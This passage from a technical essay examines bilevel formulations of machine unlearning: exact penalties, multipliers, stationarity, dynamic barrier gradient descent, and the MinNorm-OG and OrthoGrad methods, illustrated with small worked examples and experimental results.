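where S is the solution set and dist is the distance to its nearest point. Suppose that F falls by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Moving a distance d out of S then lowers F by at most ℓd and raises λG by at least λcd, so any λ above ℓ/c keeps the minimum inside S. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds*, prove this for convex objectives, with ℓ the steepest slope of F on the solution set. In the example that slope is 6, at θ = −1, and c is 2, so they guarantee exactness for weights above 3. The true threshold is lower because only the slope at θ = 1 matters.

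For convex problems, Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, identify the threshold itself. They prove that a finite weight is exact if and only if the bilevel problem has a multiplier, meaning a λ that satisfies

$$\nabla F+\lambda\nabla G=0$$

at the solution. Every weight above the multiplier is then exact too. At a kink, G has a whole range of slopes, here from 0 to 2, and one of them has to satisfy the equation. F has slope −2 at θ = 1, so the smallest multiplier is 1, as computed above.

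A multiplier always exists when the lower level is a linear program, and Friedlander and Tseng used this to find solutions with few nonzero entries. They generated six linear programs with 1,000 variables each. In the one with the most ties, the solver first returned a solution with 997 nonzero entries. Adding a small multiple of the sum of absolute values to the objective reduced the number to 102, and the solution remained optimal for the original problem. But the threshold weight on the lower level ranged from about 5 to about 6,700 across the six programs, and Friedlander and Tseng found it by solving the bilevel problem first. One objection to weighted sums therefore still holds, because a sufficient weight may exist but the user rarely knows it in advance.

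### A smooth lower level

Now let G be the squared distance from θ to the interval. It is zero inside and (θ−1)² to the right of 1. The solution set and F are the same as before, so the bilevel problem still has the solution θ = 1. The weighted sum behaves differently. Its slope to the right of 1 is 2(θ−2) + 2λ(θ−1), which is zero at

$$\theta=1+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Weight λ | Solution with absolute values | Solution with squared distance | F with squared distance |
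|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

No finite penalty weight λ puts the minimizer exactly at 1. A step of length d past the edge lowers F by about 2d and adds only λd² in penalty, so a short enough step always lowers their sum.

With the squared distance, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. For flatter objectives, it can shrink more slowly. Friedlander and Tseng show that if G grows like the distance from the solution set raised to the power γ, that distance is at most proportional to λ^(−1/(γ−1)). With γ = 4, making λ a thousand times larger reduces this bound only tenfold.

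They also show that sharp growth is nearly necessary for an exact penalty. Suppose G is convex and smooth, its solution set is bounded, and θ is otherwise unrestricted. Then G cannot grow sharply, because its slope falls to zero at the edge of the solution set, and for some quadratic F every finite weight gives the wrong answer. Training losses are mostly smooth, so the squared version of the example is the better guide to them, although they are not convex.

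Taking a square root can restore the kink. The square root of the squared distance is the distance itself, so F + λ√(G − G*) is exact for every λ ≥ 2. *Introduction to Exact Penalization for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) sets a similar repair as an exercise. Without the root, the penalized objective in that exercise is −y + αy² along one edge. The correct answer is y = 0, but this objective is negative for small positive y however large the weight α is. The repair requires knowing G* exactly. If the guess is too low by s, the penalty at distance d becomes √(d² + s), which is smooth at d = 0, so the penalty is no longer exact. Nobody knows the lowest loss a language model can reach on a given set of documents, so the square root is of little use there.

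### A multiplier that does not exist

At θ = 1 in the squared version, the slope of F is −2 and the slope of G is 0. A multiplier would have to satisfy −2 + λ·0 = 0, which is impossible. The same problem arises for every smooth, unconstrained lower level, because its gradient is zero at each minimizer. A multiplier therefore exists only where the gradient of F is also zero, and there the two objectives do not conflict to first order.

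This affects the conditions at which Reisizadeh and colleagues aim their unlearning method. With forgetting at the lower level, they look for weights that satisfy

$$\nabla L_r+\lambda\nabla L_f=0\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla L_f=0.$$

Together, these equations hold only if both gradients are zero. In the squared example, no θ satisfies both equations, because the slope of F is zero only at 2 and the slope of G is zero only between −1 and 1. An algorithm can at best make both expressions small while λ grows.

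How fast λ grows becomes clear if we allow G a tolerance ε above its minimum. The solution is then θ = 1 + √ε, and the multiplier is

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}-1.$$

The multiplier is 9 for ε = 0.01 and 99 for ε = 0.0001. It is the rate at which F improves as the tolerance increases, and it grows without bound as the tolerance shrinks to zero. *Near-Optimal Convex Simple Bilevel Optimization with a Bisection Method* (2024) gives the same warning for convex simple bilevel problems in general.

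The usual way to guarantee a finite multiplier in a convex problem is Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the constraint strictly. Here that means a point with G(θ) < G*, which cannot exist because G* is the lowest value of G. *Convergence, Duality and Well-Posedness in Convex Bilevel Optimization* (Giang-Tran, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Slater's condition therefore fails for every simple bilevel problem. A multiplier may still exist, depending on the shape of G. For example, the version with absolute values fails the condition but has the multiplier 1.

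Slater's condition is one of several constraint qualifications, and the others fare no better in general bilevel problems. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) credits Ye and Zhu with the reason. The most general optimality conditions put a multiplier on the upper-level gradient as well:

$$\lambda_0\nabla F+\lambda\nabla G=0,\qquad \lambda_0,\lambda\ge 0,\ \text{not both zero}.$$

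If ∇G is zero, λ₀ = 0 and λ = 1 satisfy this equation whatever F is. Such a multiplier is called abnormal, and it carries no information about the upper level. Ye and Zhu proved that an abnormal multiplier always exists when the constraint requires the lower-level objective to equal its optimal value. Bai and Ye later showed that an even weaker constraint qualification also fails.

According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026), Ye and Zhu identified calmness as the appropriate substitute. Roughly, a problem is calm if a tolerance of ε can improve F by at most a constant times ε. With absolute values, the improvement is about ε, so the problem is calm. With squared distance, the problem is not calm, because the improvement is about 2√ε, which exceeds any constant times ε once ε is small enough.

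We can also describe the solution without a finite multiplier. For each λ, the minimizer of the weighted sum satisfies F′ + λG′ = 0 exactly. As λ goes to infinity in the squared version, θ goes to 1 and G′ goes to 0, but λG′ tends to 2 and balances the slope of F. *Simple Bilevel Programming and Extensions Part-I* (Dempe, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) develops optimality conditions that hold along such a sequence instead of at a single point and need no constraint qualification.

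### Two kinds of instability

Because the squared version has no multiplier, a small tolerance can change F by much more than the tolerance itself. A tolerance of 0.01 moves the solution to θ = 1.1 and lowers F from 1 to 0.81, a drop 19 times as large as the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the drop is nearly 200 times as large as the tolerance. In the version with absolute values, a tolerance of 0.01 lowers F only to 0.99.

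If training leaves G slightly above its minimum, F can therefore look considerably better than it should. When forgetting is the lower level, a model that has not quite finished forgetting can have a lower retain loss than any model that has. A developer who compares two methods by their retain loss may then favor the one that forgot less, even if the two forget losses are almost the same.

The version with absolute values has a different weakness, which appears when the lower-level objective itself is slightly wrong. Add εθ to it, with ε positive but less than 2:

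$$G_\varepsilon(\theta)=|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|+\varepsilon\theta.$$

The flat stretch from −1 to 1 now slopes upwards, and the only minimizer is θ = −1. The solution jumps from 1 to −1 and F rises from 1 to 9, however small ε is. A small negative ε would have left the solution at 1. The doubled equation was unstable in the same way. A lower-level loss computed from a sample of documents always contains similar errors.

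Adding a tolerance removes the jump. The tilted objective is 2 − ε at θ = −1 and 2 + ε at θ = 1, so a tolerance of 2ε is just enough to admit θ = 1 again. With a smaller tolerance, the solution lies between −1 and 1. If ε and the tolerance are both 0.01, for example, the solution is θ = 0 and F is 4. When the tolerance is well above 2ε, the tilt barely changes the solution. A tolerance of 0.1 gives θ = 1.05 without the tilt and θ = 1.04 with a tilt of ε = 0.01.

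A moderate weight has the same effect. With ε = 0.01, the minimum of F + λG_ε is at θ = 1 for every λ from 1 to 200. It moves towards −1 as λ increases from 200 to 600, and stays at −1 for larger λ. In this example, the weighted sum with a moderate weight is therefore more reliable than the bilevel problem, which corresponds to an infinite weight and so lets an arbitrarily small error in G override F.

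Giang-Tran and colleagues object that adding a tolerance solves only a relaxed problem, and they cite earlier work that found the approach numerically unstable. The objection is sound if G is known exactly and the aim is to compute F*. But when G is an average over a sample, its exact minimizers depend partly on which data happened to be sampled, so there is little reason to require an exact minimizer.

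Deciding how large the tolerance should be is harder. It has to exceed the error in G, or the jump remains, so in the squared version with a tilt of 0.01 it must be slightly more than 0.02. But if the developer allows 0.1 as a precaution and the tilt is negligible, F falls to 0.47 and θ lies 0.32 outside the interval. Whether that is acceptable depends on what G measures. A tolerance that would be dangerous for hazardous knowledge may be harmless for general capabilities, as with the limit that Entesari and colleagues place on the retain loss.

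### Raising the weight step by step

If no fixed weight λ is enough, one can raise λ during training. Solodov (2007), in *An Explicit Descent Method for Bilevel Convex Optimization*, writes the sum as σF + G, where σ corresponds to 1/λ, and takes just one gradient step before lowering σ. For smooth convex objectives, Solodov proves without a constraint qualification that θ approaches the set of bilevel solutions if that set is bounded, F is bounded below, σ goes to zero and the values of σ sum to infinity.

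The requirement on the sum prevents σ from shrinking too fast. The squared version illustrates this when started at θ = −1 with a step size of 0.1. Inside the interval G is flat, so only σF moves θ. If σ takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum is infinite, θ reaches 1 after a little over a hundred steps. If σ takes the values 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the sum is finite, so F can move θ only a limited distance, and θ never gets beyond about −0.11. Monitoring only G would not reveal this failure, because G is zero throughout.

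Even a slow schedule has to approach the right value of F. In the squared version, the lowest value of F + λ(G − G*) is λ/(1+λ), which tends to 1, the correct F*. This property is called strong duality, and it can hold when no finite multiplier exists. Giang-Tran and colleagues prove that, in convex problems, it is equivalent to a useful guarantee: if G approaches its minimum along a sequence of points and F ends up no higher than F*, then F really does approach F*. They also give an example with two weights where the guarantee fails:

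$$F=\theta_2^2-2\theta_2+\max(0,\,100-\theta_1)^2,\qquad G=\frac{\theta_2^2}{\theta_1},$$

with θ₁ at least 1 and θ₂ between 0 and 1. G is zero only when θ₂ = 0, so F* is 0. But keep θ₂ at 1 and let θ₁ grow. G then equals 1/θ₁ and goes to zero, while F is −1 from θ₁ = 100 onwards. An algorithm that followed this path would show a lower-level loss closing in on its minimum and an upper-level value that no true solution can achieve.

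The path is possible because the weights can grow without bound. Giang-Tran and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the set of bilevel solutions is bounded. Boundedness is equivalent to a form of well-posedness in which every sequence of the kind just described has a subsequence that converges to a solution. In the example, every point with θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ ≥ 100 is a solution, so the set is unbounded. Confining the weights to a bounded region would restore the guarantee.

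Convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee progress within any particular number of steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems*, prove that no number of steps is enough for every problem if a method uses only gradients and changes only those weights for which some gradient so far has been nonzero. For any such method and any number of steps, there is a smooth convex problem whose solution lies within distance 1 of the starting point, but on which F is unchanged after the last step and still at least 1/48 away from F*. The construction resembles the chain on which gradient methods failed in the general bilevel problem. The result doesn't contradict Solodov's, because the method may succeed on that problem with more steps.

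Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore settle for the weaker goal that G is within ε of its minimum and F is at most ε above F*, but may be far below it. Their algorithm sets a target for F, tests whether some θ meets it while keeping G near its minimum, then raises or lowers the target by bisection. For smooth problems, making ε a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many steps, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In the squared version with ε = 0.01, θ = 1.1 meets the weaker goal, with F at 0.81.

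Chen, Shi and colleagues show that a growth condition on G limits how far F can fall below F*. If G grows at least as fast as the distance to its solution set raised to the power α, the shortfall in F is at most a constant times the excess in G raised to the power 1/α. When α is 2, an excess of 0.01 permits a shortfall proportional to 0.1. This bound depends on the problem and applies whatever algorithm is used. A flat lower level therefore makes the reported value of F hard to trust, even when training has worked correctly.

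### Without convexity

For a neural network, neither objective is convex, and even the global minimum of G is out of reach. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, define a more modest target. A point θ is (ε_F, ε_G)-stationary if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

$$\|\nabla G(\theta)\|^2\le\varepsilon_G\quad\text{and}\quad\|\nabla F(\theta)+\lambda\nabla G(\theta)\|^2\le\varepsilon_F.$$

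λ has no upper limit, which matters because it may have to be enormous. Cao and colleagues distinguish two cases. In Case I, both gradients are small, so neither objective can be improved much nearby. In Case II, the gradient of G is small but that of F is not. The remaining gradient of F points almost exactly opposite to the gradient of G, so any small step that noticeably lowers F also raises G.

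The squared version illustrates Case II. At θ = 1.1, the slopes of F and G are −1.8 and 0.2, so λ = 9 makes them cancel and the point is (0, 0.04)-stationary. At θ = 1.01, λ = 99 makes them cancel, and ε_G can be as small as 0.0004. At the solution of the bilevel problem, θ = 1, the slope of G is zero, so no λ can cancel F's slope of −2. The solution therefore fails the definition for any ε_F below 4, although points arbitrarily close to it pass.

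This contradicts a lemma in the same paper, where Cao and colleagues state that a point is stationary if and only if, roughly, no nearby point has a much lower G, and none with an equal or lower G has a much lower F. The point θ = 1 meets both conditions exactly, yet isn't stationary. Their proof that the conditions imply stationarity divides by the squared gradient of G, so it works only where that gradient is not zero. The converse, that a stationary point meets the conditions, is unaffected, and it is the direction a user of the algorithm needs.

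One can also replace the constraint on the value of G by the constraint ∇G = 0. The condition at a solution is then

$$\nabla F+\nabla^2G\,w=0,$$

where w is a vector instead of a single number. Cao and colleagues show that their stationary points approximately satisfy this condition if the Hessian of G changes smoothly and the distance to the nearest stationary point of G is at most proportional to its gradient. The vector w is λ times the displacement from that nearest point. In the squared example the curvature of G jumps at 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the arithmetic still shows why w can stay finite: at θ = 1.01 it is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. The disadvantage is that checking the condition directly requires second derivatives.

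### The dynamic barrier

To find stationary points, Cao and colleagues use dynamic barrier gradient descent, which Gong, Liu and Liu introduced in 2021. The method recomputes the weight at every step. It looks for the direction d closest to the gradient of F that still makes enough progress on G:

$$\min_d\;\|\nabla F-d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla G^{\top}d\;\ge\;\beta\|\nabla G\|^2,$$

and then subtracts ηd from θ, where η is the step size. The constant β, between 0 and 1, determines how much progress is enough. This small problem has the solution

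$$d=\nabla F+\lambda\nabla G,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta-\frac{\nabla F^{\top}\nabla G}{\|\nabla G\|^2}\right\}.$$

If the gradient of F already lowers G sufficiently, λ is zero and the method simply follows F. If the two gradients conflict, λ is just large enough to remove the harmful part of ∇F and add a share β of ∇G. (BLUR, the algorithm of Reisizadeh and colleagues, is built on the same idea.)

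In the squared version, a run that starts inside the interval follows F to the right, because G is flat there. To the right of 1, the slopes of F and G conflict and d reduces to βG′, so θ moves back towards 1. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from θ = 1.5, θ reaches about 1.006 after twenty steps, where λ is about 173. The multiplier grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

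Earlier analysis assumed either that λ stays bounded, which fails here, or that the steps are infinitely small. Cao and colleagues avoid both assumptions by noticing that λ matters only in combination with the gradient of G. If the gradient of F never exceeds some size M, then

$$\lambda\|\nabla G\|^2\;\le\;\beta\|\nabla G\|^2+M\|\nabla G\|,$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero with ∇G even while λ goes to infinity. They prove that, when both gradients also change at a bounded rate, the number of steps needed to find an (ε_F, ε_G)-stationary point is at most proportional to

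$$\max\left(\varepsilon_F^{-\frac{3+p}{1+p}},\;\varepsilon_G^{-\frac{3+p}{2}}\right).$$

The user picks p ≥ 0, which sets how quickly β shrinks as the planned number of steps grows. With p = 1, both exponents are −2. Since ε_F and ε_G bound squared gradients, making the gradients ten times smaller then multiplies the bound by ten thousand. A larger p favours the upper level at the expense of the lower. This was the first such result for finite steps that covers both levels without convexity. It assumes exact gradients, but language models are trained on small random batches, so their gradients are noisy. *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) handles noisy gradients by adding a small positive number to the denominator of λ.

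Cao and colleagues compared the method with fixed weights on two small problems. In one, F is (θ₁ + π/20)² + (θ₂ + 1)² and the lower level's solutions form the curve θ₂ = sin(10θ₁). With every fixed weight they tried, the gradient of G plateaued, while the dynamic barrier kept reducing it. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it seems, because the lowest point of F, (−π/20, −1), lies on the curve, so the bilevel solution is also the global minimum of the weighted sum for every positive weight. The comparison therefore tests how well each method optimizes over a wavy landscape rather than which formulation is right.

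The other problem was to approximate a matrix by a product of smaller, sparse matrices. The dynamic barrier did well for a wide range of β, whereas the results with fixed weights depended heavily on λ. This makes β easier to choose in practice than λ.

### Stationary points that solve nothing

Stationarity remains a local property, and a lower level with two valleys shows how little it can mean. Let F again be (θ−2)² and let

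$$G=(\theta^2-1)^2.$$

G is zero at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and has a local maximum of 1 at θ = 0. The bilevel solution is θ = 1, where F is 1.

At θ = −0.999, the slope of G is about 0.008 and the slope of F is about −6, so the two cancel when G is weighted by a λ of about 750. The point counts as stationary with a very small ε_G, and G is almost at its global minimum, but F is about 9. Taking small steps from this point can't show that the other valley is better, because the hill lies between them.

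The point θ = −0.001 is worse. It lies next to the top of the hill, where G is almost 1 and its slope is about 0.004. F slopes the other way, and a λ of about 1,000 balances the two slopes. Moving left would lower G but raise F, and moving right would lower F but first raise G, so this point also counts as stationary, with ε_F = 0 and ε_G = 0.000016. The dynamic barrier would eventually move from there down to −1. But the theorem guarantees only that some step of the run meets the definition of stationarity, and a run that starts at −0.001 meets it before its first step.

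## Unlearning in a model that fits all its training data

A network with many more weights than training examples can usually fit every example exactly, which researchers call interpolation. Its lowest possible loss under squared error is then zero. Knowing this minimum removes one difficulty of the earlier examples, where the minimum of the lower-level objective was unknown, but interpolation creates another. Suppose a developer must remove the influence of a few examples from such a network. The original weights already fit all the other examples exactly, so they minimize the retain loss. If unlearning means finding any minimizer of the retain loss, the developer can satisfy the definition by returning the original model unchanged.

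Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that earlier work used this definition for models with fewer weights than examples, where it made sense. For interpolating models they propose to pick the simplest of the minimizers:

$$\min_\theta\; R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L_r(\theta').$$

Here R measures the model's complexity, for example as the sum of its squared weights or the number of its hidden units. This is a simple bilevel problem with retention at the lower level. The upper level is unusual because it has no forget loss, so the forget set doesn't appear in the formula. The hope is that the simplest model that fits the retained data has no capacity left to store anything else.

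### An example with two weights

Take a linear model with weights a and b, which predicts ax₁ + bx₂ for the input (x₁, x₂). The retain set is the input (1, 0) with target 1, and the forget set is the input (1, 1) with target 3. Fitting both examples requires a = 1 and a + b = 3, so training gives the weights (1, 2).

The retained example doesn't constrain b. Every pair (1, b) minimizes the retain loss, including the original (1, 2), which still predicts 3 on the forgotten input. Gradient descent on the retained example therefore leaves the parameters unchanged if it starts from (1, 2). The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 0), which predicts 1 on the forgotten input. Gradient descent on the retained example alone also ends at (1, 0) if it starts from zero, because the retain loss doesn't depend on b. The definition of Block and colleagues therefore agrees with retraining from scratch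 in this example.

The sum of squares, 1 + b², has exactly one minimizer among the pairs (1, b). It may seem more natural to put forgetting at the upper level and maximize the error on the forgotten input, but that problem, like gradient ascent on a language model, has no solution. The squared error is (1 + b − 3)² = (b − 2)², which is 10,000 at b = 102 and keeps growing as b increases.

That minimizer is also stable under some changes to the data. If the retained target changes from 1 to 1.01, the solution moves to (1.01, 0). But near-duplicates in the retain set can make it unstable. Suppose the retain set gains a second example with input (1, 0.001) and target 1.002, perhaps because someone measured the same thing twice with a small error. Then only b = 2 fits both retained examples exactly, and the "simplest" model is the original one. If the second target were 0.999, b would have to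 be −1. The retained data hardly constrain b, but requiring an exact fit makes its value depend on errors of a thousandth. A tolerance fixes this, as it did for the tilted objective in the one-weight example. Allowing a total squared error of 0.000004 makes (1, 0) acceptable again in the first case.

### Why loss gradients stop working

For squared loss, the gradient on an example with target y is

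$$\nabla\big(f(\theta,x)-y\big)^2=2\big(f(\theta,x)-y\big)\,\nabla f(\theta,x),$$

where f(θ, x) is the model's prediction. At (1, 2) both predictions are exactly right, so the gradient is zero on the retained example and also on the forgotten one. Descending on the first and ascending on the second both leave the weights where they are.

Theorem 2.1 of Block and colleagues covers every unlearning method that starts from the original weights and adds some matrix times the retain-loss gradient, some matrix times the forget-loss gradient, and random noise that averages to zero. The matrices allow for methods that rescale the gradients using the curvature of the loss, as Newton's method does. If the original model fits all its data exactly, and the loss on an example is lowest when the prediction is right, the result is the original weights plus the noise. This is because each example's loss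 is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and both gradient terms are zero.

The theorem requires an exact fit, but real training stops slightly short of one. Suppose it stops at (a, b) = (1, 2.001), so the prediction on the forgotten input is 3.001. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on that input by 1.4, and twenty steps increase it from 0.001 to 0.84. The weights do move, but not usefully. The direction depends on the sign of the leftover training error, so the prediction would have fallen instead of risen if training had stopped at b = 1.999. Ascent also changes a as much as b, which raises the retained prediction from 1 to about 1.42.

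This problem is less serious for classifiers and language models, because no finite weights of the usual kind bring their standard loss to zero. The gradient is small but not zero, and the remaining error always has the same sign, so gradient ascent starts by making the right answer less likely. This may partly explain why Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found that loss-based methods often work well on overparameterized image classifiers. They varied the width of the networks and tuned each method on validation data, and the results depended on whether the goal was privacy or removing a bias. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also gives proofs for gradient ascent on small networks. Theorem 2.1 therefore doesn't show that gradient ascent fails in general.

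### A constraint whose gradients survive

Interpolation also provides a solution. Because the lowest retain loss is zero, θ minimizes it exactly when f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every retained example. The gradient of a prediction doesn't vanish when the prediction is right. In the two-weight example, the gradient of the prediction on the retained input is the input itself, (1, 0), whatever the weights are.

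Writing the constraint in terms of the retained predictions restores the multiplier that smooth simple bilevel problems normally lack. At the solution (1, 0), the gradient of a² + b² is (2, 0), and a multiplier of −2 on the constraint's gradient, (1, 0), cancels it. In general, a finite multiplier exists at a solution whenever R is smooth and the gradients of the retained predictions are linearly independent. If the constraint stays in terms of the loss, no finite weight on the loss is enough, as with the squared distance in the one-weight example.

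The equations are still hard to solve for a deep network, so Block and colleagues replace them with a linear approximation around the original weights θ₀. A small change Δ alters the prediction on xᵢ by about ∇f(θ₀, xᵢ)ᵀΔ. Requiring each of these to be zero gives

$$\min_\Delta\; R(\theta_0+\Delta)+\hat R(\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta_0,x_i)^{\top}\Delta=0\ \text{ for every retained } x_i.$$

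The extra term R̂ discourages changes that would make the approximation poor. In the two-weight example, Δ must be orthogonal to (1, 0), so only b can change. The sum of squares is smallest at Δ = (0, −2), which takes the weights directly to (1, 0).

A slightly more complicated model needs the extra term R̂. Let the prediction be w₁w₂x, with original weights (2, 0.5) and a retained input of 1 with target 1. At these weights, the gradient of the prediction on the retained input is (0.5, 2). Without R̂, the best change orthogonal to this gradient moves the weights to about (0.24, 0.94), and the prediction falls from 1 to 0.22. A tenth of that change moves the weights to about (1.82, 0.54), where the prediction is still 0.99.

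### MinNorm-OG step by step

The practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, makes many such small updates. It measures complexity by the sum of squared weights and sets R̂ = ρ‖Δ‖², where the user picks ρ ≥ 0. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of retained examples and compute the gradient of the model's output on each.
2. Split the current weight vector θ into a part that is a combination of those gradients and a remainder, p, that is orthogonal to all of them.
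3. Subtract p/(1 + ρ) from θ.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the retain loss of the batch, to repair whatever the approximation broke.

The third step solves the small problem exactly. Any allowed Δ is orthogonal to the gradients, so it can reduce only the remainder p. The best Δ minimizes ‖p + Δ‖² + ρ‖Δ‖², and setting the slope to zero gives Δ = −p/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 3, each round in the two-weight example removes a quarter of b, which falls from 2 to 1.5, then to 1.125, and to about 0.11 after ten rounds. The weight a stays at 1.

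MinNorm-OG is thus a kind of weight decay (shrinking all weights slightly during training) confined to directions that don't affect the retained outputs in the batch. It doesn't use the forget set. This is convenient if the developer has already deleted that data, but it means that only the retain set determines what the model keeps. If the model has a third weight, c, and c = 1 encodes something useful that no available retained example tests, MinNorm-OG will shrink c to zero along with b. Even when a retained example does test c, a batch without that example shrinks c, and later batches must restore it. A larger ρ limits the damage per batch.

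The approach forgets everything the retained data do not require. This is appropriate for a deletion request, where retraining would do the same, but not for a developer who wants to remove one hazardous subject and keep abilities that nobody thought to list. For language models, this seems to be the approach's most serious practical weakness, because no retain set fully covers their abilities.

### What the guarantees cover

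Block and colleagues prove guarantees for three kinds of model, and these weaken as the models become more realistic.

For linear models, solving the relaxed problem gives the exact unlearning solution for any complexity measure, without the extra term R̂. The linear approximation has no error in this case, so the same weights satisfy both the relaxed constraint and the true one.

A linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Its output is linear in the input but not in the weights, as with w₁w₂x above. The guarantee is again exact for these networks, but only if R is the operator norm (the largest factor by which the network can stretch an input) and R̂ has a suitable form.

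For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, R is the width, meaning the number of hidden units. The relaxed solution then fits all the retained data with no more hidden units than there are retained examples. Such a small network exists because, with the hidden units fixed, the output is linear in the last layer's weights. Fitting n retained examples then means solving n linear equations, and if these have a solution, they have one with at most n nonzero weights. But n is only an upper bound on the number of units needed, so this result doesn't establish that the network is the simplest one. A narrower network could also, in principle, keep hidden units that the forgotten data helped to shape. No comparable guarantee covers deep nonlinear networks, for which MinNorm-OG is a heuristic.

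### Three experiments

The experiments test whether the algorithm finds the model that retraining on the retained data would have produced. In each experiment, that model is visibly different from the one trained on the full data.

In the data poisoning experiment, a small network learns a curve from points on y = sin(x) and a few points off it, which form the forget set. The original network's curve bends away from the sine curve to pass through the forget set. Block and colleagues ran each method for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, and compared the resulting curves for x between −15 and 15 with the sine curve and a retrained network's curve. One baseline, ordinary gradient descent on the retained points, illustrates the theory well because the network already fits those points, leaving almost no error to correct.

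The label erasure experiment uses coloured copies of images, and the network has to name both the object and the colour. The retained images are all grey. A network trained only on them would call every image grey, so unlearning succeeds if the network stops predicting any other colour but still recognizes the objects. A later version used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two standard collections of small photographs.

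In the representation collapse test, colour alone is enough to tell the classes apart in the retained images, but the forget set contains images that break this pattern. The original network was trained on both sets, so it had to learn shapes. A network trained only on the retained images would learn the easier colour rule, so an unlearning method succeeds if it makes the original network do the same. This is a fair test of whether unlearning imitates retraining, but imitating retraining can destroy a good feature, which a developer who cares about capabilities would count as a failure.

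Block and colleagues report that MinNorm-OG outperformed existing methods across their experiments, including NPO in the later comparisons. The tests are small, though, and designed so that a simpler model is the right answer. They support the claim that the algorithm can find such a model, but they don't show whether simplicity is the right goal for a large language model.

### The same geometry with a forget loss

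OrthoGrad uses nearly the same projection but a different rule for where to move the weights. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues designed it in *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) for developers who have only a small part of the original training data. They start from the set of weight settings that leave the loss on every retained example unchanged. If the gradients of those losses are linearly independent, this set is a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of retained examples. To stay on it, an update must be orthogonal to every gradient.

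Each step of OrthoGrad computes the average gradient g_u of the standard loss on a forget batch and a separate gradient for each example in a retain batch. It subtracts from g_u everything that lies along the retain gradients, which leaves g_u^⊥. The weights then move against

$$g=\alpha\,\bar g_r-(1-\alpha)\,g_u^{\perp},$$

where ḡ_r is the average retain gradient and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. So the algorithm still ascends the loss on the forget set, and adds some ordinary training on the retain set. It also confines the changes to low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that developers often train in place of the full weights.

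In the two-weight example, the forget gradient points along (1, 1) and the retain gradient along (1, 0), so the projected step changes only b. That protects a, but b moves away from 2 without limit. With the third weight c, the projected step doesn't change c, whereas MinNorm-OG erases it. OrthoGrad therefore preserves abilities outside the retain set better, as long as the forget gradient doesn't involve them. However, the formula has no solution, so the final model depends on a stopping rule. Shamsian and colleagues usually stop when accuracy on the forget set has fallen to the original model's accuracy on test data.

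The geometric argument also fails in the setting Block and colleagues start from, where the model fits all its training data exactly. The gradient of every retained loss is then zero, so the gradients can't be linearly independent and provide no directions to project against. A model that fits the data almost exactly still has tiny gradients with informative directions, so the algorithm can run. MinNorm-OG avoids the problem by using gradients of the model's outputs instead.

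Treating each retained example separately matters a good deal, because a step orthogonal to the average gradient can still help one example and harm another. Shamsian and colleagues tested this by making Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recognition model, unable to transcribe a particular speaker. The table gives word error rates, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, averaged over five speakers.

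| Method | New recordings of the forgotten speaker | Other speakers (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Projection against the average gradient, with adapters | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| Projection against each gradient, with adapters | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |
| GDR-GMA, an earlier projection method | 94.8 | 32.5 |
| NegGrad+, ascent and descent without projection | 94.9 | 85.9 |

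The test error also varied much more between speakers with the average gradient (a standard deviation of 25.7 points) than with the separate gradients (0.3 points).

The results on images are more mixed. Shamsian and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-18 classifier forget 5,000 random images from ImageNet, with 10,000 images to retain. OrthoGrad lowered accuracy on the forget set from 79.0 to 70.0 per cent, close to its target of 69.8, while test accuracy fell only from 69.8 to 67.6. Two other methods, SSD and SCRUB, did better when the task was to forget a whole class. Both kept test accuracy above 69 per cent, compared with 67.3 for OrthoGrad. When the retained images came from a different source than the training data, OrthoGrad had the best combined score for random forgetting, but its test accuracy still dropped from 82.0 to 68.4 per cent.

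In the ImageNet experiments, a network retrained from scratch on the 10,000 retained images reached a test accuracy of only 5.7 per cent. With so little data, the retrained model is useless for defining what unlearning should produce, and the simplest model that fits those images is unlikely to be much better.

### Whose simplest model?

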